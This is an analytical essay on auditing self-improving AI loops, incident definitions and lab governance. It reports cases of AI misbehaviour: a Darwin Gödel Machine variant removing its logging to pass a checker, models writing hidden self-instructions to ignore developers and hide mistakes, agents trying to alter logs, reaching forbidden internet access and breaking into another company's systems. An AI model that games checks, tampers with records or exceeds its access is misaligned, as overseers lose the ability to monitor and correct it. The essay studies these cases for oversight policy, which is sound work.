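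The rule therefore extends to a laboratory's experiments only while their results can still be rolled back. Retraining a small model in a sandbox qualifies, because deleting the results undoes the work. A signature is needed before a model's output joins the training data for its successor, or before new weights run on a system connected to the outside world. Some legal schemes similarly approve a range of changes in advance and require a new decision for anything outside it. To sign responsibly, a person at the laboratory would need to know which later models and datasets the change would affect, and whether the laboratory could rebuild all of them without it.

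## Is a loop that cannot be audited already an incident?

A signature for a change that shapes the next model means little without an audit trail showing which models and datasets the change has affected. Most engineers would probably call a missing trail bad practice. A stricter view is that a self-improvement loop without a trustworthy trail is already an incident, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

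Nobody seems to have published a full argument for the stricter view. A reconstruction might run like this:

1. A self-improvement loop changes its own behaviour.
2. Without a trustworthy record, nobody can tell whether a harmful change has occurred.
3. Safe operation requires that somebody can tell.
4. So an operator who runs a loop without such a record is not running it safely.
5. An operator should respond to unsafe operation as it would to an incident, by stopping, investigating and reporting.
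6. So the missing record itself calls for an incident response.

A self-improving loop changes its own behaviour by definition, but the claim that nobody can tell without a record is too strong for small loops. If the airline lost its audit trail, the manager could still read the current prompt and run it on the stored conversations. A good test would catch a prompt that leads to liars being paid, even without a record of its history. But the manager couldn't find out how long this had been happening, or whether the loop had also changed the stored conversations. When a loop changes a model's weights, the operator depends far more on the record, because reading the current weights reveals almost nothing.

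A loop can be safe even when nobody is able to verify that it is. Karpathy's agent spent two days tuning a toy model, and if its log had vanished, the worst outcome would have been two wasted days of computing. The argument applies only to loops that can do serious or lasting harm. Even then, whether an unsafe loop calls for incident response depends on how "incident" is defined.

It also matters how the record came to be missing. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that the airline's loop makes a harmful change. Suppose also that the log breaks in 2% of ordinary weeks, but in 30% of weeks with a harmful change, because a change that games the test sometimes breaks the log as well. These figures are invented, but with them a broken log raises the chance that something harmful happened that week to

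(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 13%

If the airline never kept a log, the lack of one is no evidence about this particular week, and the chance stays at 1%. The manager knows equally little about the changes in both cases, but has much more reason for alarm if an existing log has disappeared.

### What makes a loop auditable

A log needs five properties before an auditor can rely on it, and a loop can fail to provide any of them.

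| The record is | What the airline would need | How a loop can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every proposed sentence, including the rejected ones, with its test results | It logs only accepted changes, so nobody knows whether 161 was the first score or the best of 300 |
| Beyond the loop's reach | The agent can add entries but cannot edit or delete them | It shortens its own log to save space |
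| Attributable | Each entry names the version that proposed the change and the person who authorised it | Ten agents share one login |
| Replayable | The airline can rerun the comparison with the same prompts, model and conversations | The provider has withdrawn the model |
| Understandable | The manager can work out what the agent will now do differently | The change consists of a million altered weights |

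An old technique makes later tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint. The logging software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the loop edits entry 12, the fingerprints from entry 12 onwards no longer match. The operator only has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the loop can't write. But the chain can't show an action that the loop never logged, so something outside the loop has to keep its own record. The airline could compare the refunds in its agent's log with the refunds in its bank statement, which the agent can't edit.

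Replays are never exact. If 8% of outcomes change by chance, as in Wang and Qi's experiments, 16 of the airline's 200 conversations will change. Some will improve and others will get worse, so the total will typically move by only about four (the square root of 16). A replay total of 158 instead of 161 is fine, but 140 needs explaining.

Loops that write their own summaries are a particular problem. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that added instructions to the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said models often followed their instructions to hide mistakes (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*,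 Hürriyet Daily News).

This resembles self-improvement in form, since a system changed its own later behaviour by writing text for itself, though no acceptance gate had tested the text. It also shows why a summary is a poor substitute for a transcript. An auditor who read only the summary would see only what the model had written for its own purposes.

The last property is the hardest to secure, because even a perfect record is of little use to a reviewer who can't follow it.

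### The loop that removed its own log

The best-known case of a loop damaging its own record is the Darwin Gödel Machine. To stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run tests, its developers wrote a checker that searched the agent's log for markers of real tool use. One version then got a perfect score by removing the logging of those markers, which left the checker with nothing to flag. The developers had told the system not to do this. So and colleagues cite the case as an example of how self-evolution can weaken safety.

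The loop kept whatever scored well, including deleting the evidence, so it didn't need to intend any deception. If the loop can access a log that a checker depends on, it will therefore optimise that log too.

Logs are also at risk of being cut when no score depends on them, because they take up space and time without helping the agent finish its tasks. When So and colleagues asked a model to make a harness cheaper to run, the gates accepted ten edits to the safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. A loop with the same instructions might well reduce logging too.

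But the case doesn't fully support the argument, because the developers found out. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the code of earlier versions in an archive that the agent can't rewrite, so the developers could compare versions and see where the logging had disappeared. The record of code changes was intact even though the record of the agent's actions was broken, which is a good reason to keep two records in different places. The claim that "nobody can tell" is therefore false of this loop, though it would have been true if the archive had been editable too.

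### What other fields call an incident

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act with an immediate effect, such as a pilot pressing the wrong switch. A latent condition is a weakness, such as a gap in training or a badly designed alarm, that may exist in a system for years and does harm only when something else goes wrong. Reason thought every organisation has latent conditions but can find and fix them before an accident.

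In these terms, a missing audit trail is a latent condition, not an accident. It is an unusually bad one because it can hide others, including every harmful change the loop made while the trail was missing. A gap in training, by comparison, doesn't stop anyone from noticing a faulty alarm.

Formal definitions of "incident" differ mainly in whether they require harm. The OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines incidents in aviation, and the International Nuclear Event Scale rates nuclear events from 0 to 7.

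| Term | What it covers | Does it cover a loop with no record that has done no harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | An event or circumstance in which an AI system leads to harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment | No |
| OECD: AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Yes, if the loop could plausibly do such harm |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | No |
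| SB 53: critical safety incident | Three kinds that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a fourth in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Only if the model used deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| ICAO: incident | An occurrence, short of an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of operation | Arguably |
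| Nuclear scale, level 2: incident | Includes significant failures in safety provisions with no actual consequences | Yes, by analogy, if the failure is significant |

The stricter view has some precedent. On the nuclear scale, a serious failure of protection counts as an "incident" even if it hurt nobody, and aviation's definition includes events that could have affected safety. In computer security, American federal law counts a violation of security policy as an incident whether or not any data leaks. An operator whose written policy requires every change to be logged could therefore call an unlogged change an incident in the security sense.

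AI law mostly follows the other tradition. The EU definition and three of California's four categories would not cover the airline's loop, or a laboratory's, when its log failed. California's fourth category might cover a frontier model that tampered with its monitoring, but not a developer that had never built the monitoring.

The European rules have another gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the reporting duties apply once a company places a model on the market. They may not cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory, where the most powerful loops run.

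### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating acted outside the limits set for them, and in July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describe in unusual detail how long OpenAI took to find out.

| Date | What OpenAI's people or monitors noticed, and what followed |
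|---|---|
| 12 May | The first trace in the timeline that OpenAI later reconstructed |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating in an unauthorised way, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage; responders take the affected system offline and make repairs |
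| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads to the discovery, and the next day OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face |

The discovery came 68 days after the first trace and 22 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

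People at OpenAI had set up the training runs and the tests, and the agents were trying to score well on them, not editing their own code. But training, like a self-improving loop, keeps what scores well. OpenAI found afterwards that some agents had been rewarded for exploiting their environment, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run. An acceptance gate based only on the score would also let through exploits that raise it.

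OpenAI had saved the models' chains of thought, and its staff found the behaviour when they went through them after the break-in. Some models had tried to alter their logs to mislead the automatic graders, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Investigators could reconstruct events day by day from the record. However, OpenAI's monitors for reading the models' reasoning didn't run on these evaluations, so nobody read that reasoning for weeks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

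Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool. The logs were therefore also less safe than they looked, and investigators were fortunate that they survived as well as they did.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be slightly generous, since the company improved the monitors in hindsight. Even if the estimate is right, a day is much less than the roughly six weeks between the internal team's observation and the break-in. The people who handled the July alert had authority to act, but their leaders didn't know about the agents' unauthorised communication or understand its significance. Better software for reading the record would have helped, but telling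 the right person in May might have helped far more.

An unread record therefore has much the same effect as a missing one until somebody opens it. Suppose the log is perfect, and a fault in the airline's new prompt starts at a random time and loses $2,500 a day. If the manager reads the log every Monday, the fault will run for three and a half days on average and cost about $8,750. If nobody reads the log until the monthly accounts, it will run for about 15 days and cost about $37,500. Unlike a missing log, an unread one can still be read later, which is how OpenAI came to know as much as it does.

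### Two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks from late July, its first pause in development for safety reasons. According to Forlini, its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and it had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a critical cybersecurity risk. So the first pause doesn't show how a laboratory would respond if a gap in its oversight were the only problem.

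The second pause is a better test. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such event OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August. Nobody has reported any harm from it, but OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

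The company's reason is close to the argument about audit. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". One of those assumptions turned out to be false. The gap was in the network controls rather than the record, but in either case, when a protection that the safety case relies on fails, the operator no longer has grounds to call the work safe, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

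In July, the evaluations resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise. In September, OpenAI checked its repairs and had teams of agents try to break out again before resuming training. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The tests found previously unknown weaknesses, which justified the wait. A useful rule should therefore require the operator to stop and specify what the operator has to find out before starting again.

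A purer example of an audit gap came to light in October, when the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The report does not describe any agent doing so. OpenAI says it has fixed every such weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. By the OECD's definitions, this looks like a hazard. On the stricter view, it would have been an incident from the day the weakness appeared, even if no one knew of it.

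### What the label would cost

That example shows how broadly the stricter view defines "incident". If a gap that nobody used and a break-in at another company both count as incidents, the number of incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous a laboratory's work is. A company that looked hard for gaps would also report more incidents than one that didn't look. The nuclear scale grades events, so a level 2 incident can't be mistaken for a level 7 accident. AI laboratories have no grading scale in general use.

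Reports could also become too numerous to read. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. If each lost part of its record once a year, the company would have about 82 gaps a day to report. American aviation shows that a large volume can be manageable. Expert analysts screen the roughly 100,000 reports a year that NASA receives through aviation's voluntary system for near misses. But Anthropic's automatic systems already flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those.

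By the same argument, some ordinary software would count as an incident too. A spam filter that learns from what its users mark as junk changes its behaviour every day, and few companies could replay an earlier version. The same is true of a shop's recommendations. Most readers will conclude from this that a premise is wrong, and I think they would be right. The premise to give up is that a system can operate safely only if someone can tell that it is doing so.

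A narrow label also has drawbacks. OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts to a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The public learned of it from journalists, at least partly because of how the company had classified it.

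The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, wouldn't clearly have required the company to report the wiki incident. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

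OpenAI has since dropped harm as a condition for disclosure. Under the voluntary framework it announced in September, an event need not be part of a pattern either. Fried and Sabin report that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones may take longer. Employees who think a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if their colleagues disagree. But the framework covers what models do, such as evading oversight or acting without permission, so a log that fails because of an ordinary bug would probably not qualify, even if it left a week of a loop's changes unrecorded.

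### A gap that stops the loop

A weaker claim avoids most of these problems: an audit gap should stop the loop, and the operator should report it as a hazard. This keeps the parts of an incident response that protect people, without calling the gap an incident. It also matches how other industries treat broken instruments.

American rules let a private operator fly for up to 15 days with a broken flight recorder, and for 15 more if the repair needs them. The maintenance records have to show when it failed, and a sign in the cockpit has to warn the pilot. Nobody calls the broken recorder an accident, but the operator has a deadline for fixing it. A nuclear plant's operating licence sets how long the plant may run with a particular safety instrument out of action before it has to shut down. When audit logging fails at a company that handles card payments, the company has to restore it promptly,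 record how long it was down and find out whether anything went wrong in the meantime.

An aircraft can keep flying for a time without a recorder because the aircraft does not change from one day to the next. A self-improvement loop may change within hours, which is a good reason to allow loops much less time without a log, and to allow none for a loop that changes a frontier model's weights. The airline's loop could reasonably keep testing prompts while its log was down, as long as it put none of them live.

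*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven separate choices in designing a reporting system, along with who has to report and what happens afterwards. A regulator or a company can therefore require a report on a harmless gap without deciding that it was an incident, so the label matters less than the duty to report. It can also let operators report small gaps in a monthly batch, which would combine Anthropic's hypothetical 82 a day into one document each month.

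Before finding any harm, the operator should treat a gap in the record as an incident only if the loop itself deleted or altered the record, or had the means to and nobody can rule out that it did. A log that disappeared in the same change that raised the score is strong evidence that the score is wrong, as it was with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whereas a log lost in a data centre outage is weak evidence of any other problem. Because intruders wipe logs, security teams already treat a wiped server log as an incident.

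| What happened to the record | Response |
|---|---|
| The operator never kept one | Stop the loop, report a hazard, and build the record before restarting |
| An outage or bug interrupted it | Stop live changes, report a hazard, and check what changed during the gap |
| The loop removed or altered it, or may have done | Stop everything, preserve what is left, and respond as to an incident |

Stopping the loop doesn't undo the changes it has already made. If the airline's log fails on Thursday and the manager notices on Monday, the prompt may have changed several times by then, and the latest version is still in use with customers. The manager should restore Thursday's prompt, or at least test Monday's as if it were a new proposal. For a laboratory, going back may mean giving up a model. When OpenAI paused in September, it said it would not resume training the model that had reached the internet,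 even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

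## Who decides when a loop may run, and what do the rules require?

Neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get permission before it lets a model work on its successor. The developer therefore decides whether the loop may run, and usually also judges whether it is safe. OpenAI, for example, stopped its own training in September and decided for itself when to start again.

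For a small loop, the vendor sets the default and the operator can change it. The operator is also responsible for the result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It would presumably have ruled the same way if the chatbot had rewritten its own prompt.

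### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards for each. All three cover AI that automates AI research. The versions in force in August 2026 dated from April 2025 (OpenAI), April 2026 (Google DeepMind) and July 2026 (Anthropic). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical.

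| Developer | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | The same |
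| Anthropic | AI packs two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one | A risk report that argues the risk is acceptable | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress; at a higher level, it can replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies |

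OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires only about twice the historical pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had recently accelerated by about the same factor of two. METR and Anthropic's framework measure progress differently, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. But the estimate is close enough that it matters a great deal who decides whether Anthropic has crossed it.

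In each case, someone inside the company decides. At OpenAI, the safety group makes recommendations, which the leadership may approve or reject. The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to say so publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators in the report on GPT-5.5's safety tests, and that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. I find the second objection more worrying, because a halt that lasts until the company has specified its safeguards could be very short or very long, and nobody can predict which.

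Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, citing competition from less careful developers, Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It can still choose to pause, but the framework no longer requires it to.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer

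OpenAI has since added rules that apply while a model is in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in August the company began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at or above the level of its Sol models. Before that, it had monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. By October, the company was monitoring every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation, as well as its staff's use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

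Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which review its reasoning and tool use. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run, which is the right default. When an agent in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

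All this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. A laboratory in a close race may be tempted to save that computing power, and OpenAI's commitment is voluntary.

Otherwise, people are involved between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to customers) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, so its involvement isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's eventual goal is for these documents to be full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

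Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for the model's behaviour and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that accepts shutdown is much safer to leave running, but someone still has to notice when it needs to be shut down.

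### Letting outsiders look

In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of the four is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

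Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

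That restriction matters especially for self-improvement. An assessor who read staff messages might have detected the unauthorised communication between agents that one OpenAI team noticed in May.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The Beijing statement did not specify how much one approval covers. Medical regulators have had to decide this because software that reads scans may improve after they approve it. Requiring a new application for every update would make patients wait months for a better version, but without any new applications, the approval would soon no longer match the product in use.

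In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, which require a new application for significant changes.

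A hypothetical program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its plan lets the maker retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The maker tests each retrained version on 400 X-rays that it has never used for training. The new version may replace the old one only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs it finds lies above 90%, and if it raises no more false alarms than the old version.

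A version that finds 376 of the 400 scores 94%, with an interval that starts at about 91%, so it can go to hospitals, while one that finds 368 scores 92% but stays in the laboratory because its interval starts at about 89%. The maker has to go back to the FDA if it wants the program to look for tumours as well, however well the new version scores.

This is close to what the airline's manager did by limiting the loop to the refunds paragraph and five accepted changes. The difference is that a regulator has also checked the test. A self-improvement loop could exploit such a plan in a way that a human team probably wouldn't, though. A version whose true rate was exactly 90% would have about a 2.5% chance of passing. If a loop tried 30 such versions, each on fresh X-rays, the chance that at least one got through would be

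1 − 0.975³⁰ ≈ 53%

A plan for a loop must therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as attempts increase. It must also describe the permitted changes in advance, which suits a scanner program much better than a laboratory that hopes its agents will find a new training method.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. The provider has to assess a system against the Act's requirements before selling it. If the system keeps learning after that, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification". An unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act does count, as does any change to the system's purpose, and the provider then has to assess the system again.

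A hiring program can adjust the weight it gives to work experience every month without a new assessment, as long as it stays within limits that its provider has documented and tested. If the loop changes the program to read applicants' social media posts because doing so raises its score, that is almost certainly a substantial modification, even if the edit is a single line.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the Act requires that they be made aware of automation bias. These rules don't require a person to approve each change, so a provider could comply while running a loop unattended within documented limits, as long as someone can interrupt it.

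Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The airline's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk in any case. The Act's main requirement for it is that customers be told they are talking to a machine.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As a rough test under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that alters another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the alteration used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Rewriting a harness uses no training compute, so it could never meet this test. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, which is when a laboratory's loops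 mostly run.

California's SB 53 reaches further into what developers do internally. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to this law and to the EU's code of practice. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons, so the state can enforce a promise to pause only while the company keeps that promise in the framework.

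### A name on the algorithm

American financial rules hold brokers responsible for the automated systems they use and require them to name the people who supervise those systems, according to an article in National Law Review. Since 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing a stock-trading algorithm, significantly modifying it or supervising that work day to day has had to register and pass an exam. The article suggests that AI developers similarly appoint a senior person who understands the system and can pause it, and that they require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

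Naming a supervisor makes it easy to establish who is responsible, and a regulator doesn't need to understand the algorithm. It's less clear that it prevents accidents. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, left old code active on the eighth, and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, even though Knight had supervisors and was subject to rules on automated trading. Regulators later fined it $12 million for breaking those rules.

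The word "modifying" also fits poorly when a system modifies itself. If the loop rewrites a trading algorithm overnight, the person responsible is presumably whoever enabled the loop, who may never have seen the change. A firm could solve this by treating activation itself as a modification and having a registered person sign for it.

### What happens between assessments

All these schemes depend on someone noticing that a system has changed enough to need another assessment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the laboratories' frameworks focus on the wrong changes. The laboratories test their models with good harnesses, but the main trigger for a new assessment is an event in training, such as a completed round of post-training or a large increase in computing power. If agents rewrite the harness between two such events, nothing prompts anyone to test the system again.

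The outer loop in AIDE² kept seven rewrites in eight days without changing the model's weights. At that pace, a system reassessed every two months would accumulate about 50 rewrites between assessments. Most would probably be harmless, and the later ones might add very little, but its laboratory would be running a different system from the one it had tested.

It is still a hypothesis that a new harness gives a frozen model dangerous new abilities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would give one model four harnesses in turn. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write tools and keep them. With each harness, researchers would count how many tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stays the same, a richer harness only helps the model reach the same answers sooner, and for those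 harnesses an auditor can check the model alone without missing anything. If the count rises, the auditor has to check the harness too.

The same count would be a sensible trigger for reassessment. A laboratory could run a fixed set of hard tasks weekly and reassess the whole system whenever it solved several that it had previously failed. This would use computing power and produce some false alarms, but the trigger would depend on what the system can do, regardless of which part had changed.

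OpenAI's latest proposal could have the same blind spot. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to prove their safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is hard to game and easy to compare, but it measures only the model, so an agent could rewrite every tool around a frozen model without changing the figure. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, and developers would have to rely mostly on those to measure self-improvement.

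### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei suggested that legislation set the delay at 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

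The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically supposes that, after recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months.

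Even 84 days overstates the delay, because research doesn't stop while the new model waits. Anthropic can go on using the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does, the time lost in a wait of 14 days is only

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

and a wait of 90 days costs 15. As a brake, then, the 14-day rule is very weak. It makes more sense as time to examine a model before it can influence its successor, and two weeks of careful testing might well find a planted fault or a bad habit. But as Anthropic has worded the commitment, the wait ends when the 14 days are up, whatever anyone has found. A rule that also required a named person to sign on day 14 would cost almost nothing more.

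The waiting period is part of a larger plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a rule that ties further progress to safety. Common Dreams reports that the assessments would come before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and that the government could block a model that failed independent tests. This would move part of the decision out of the company for the first time. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause or a ban neither feasible nor desirable.

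Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects voluntary frameworks to be insufficient. He thinks they may have to become widely mandated standards, checked by auditors, governments or international bodies. He would combine stronger oversight with coordinated slowdowns, and expects confidence in monitoring to limit how fast development can safely go.

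Others are still working out what should trigger such measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to agree with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds and on whom to alert when a system crosses one. The institute started it because nobody agrees which signals should lead to closer monitoring and which to a pause. Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, look for policies that would work whether progress is fast or slow. They stress that research agents already have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Rules about who may approve a loop would do little to prevent this, because an intruder could steer the loop after it was approved.

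### If only one developer holds back

Anthropic argues that a worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped, because a laboratory that pauses alone mainly changes who is ahead. The pause would also need agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Checking compliance with a slowdown is the hard part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many other uses. A developer that cheats could also take the lead. Treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles drew on decades of work, and Anthropic doubts that there is that much time. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call to slow down wasn't genuine and that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at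 full speed.

Amodei calls his answer to the problem of the lone developer a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some people take jobs there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, so it deserves some scepticism. But Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators this autumn and OpenAI now has them too, although political pressure after the Hugging Face break-in may explain that better than recruitment.

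The objection to pausing unilaterally is also much weaker when the pause is short. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI paused training twice and accepted the competitive disadvantage. Both companies are still at the frontier. A developer whose rivals have paused for weeks needs a better reason than competition for saying it can't wait a day for a signature.
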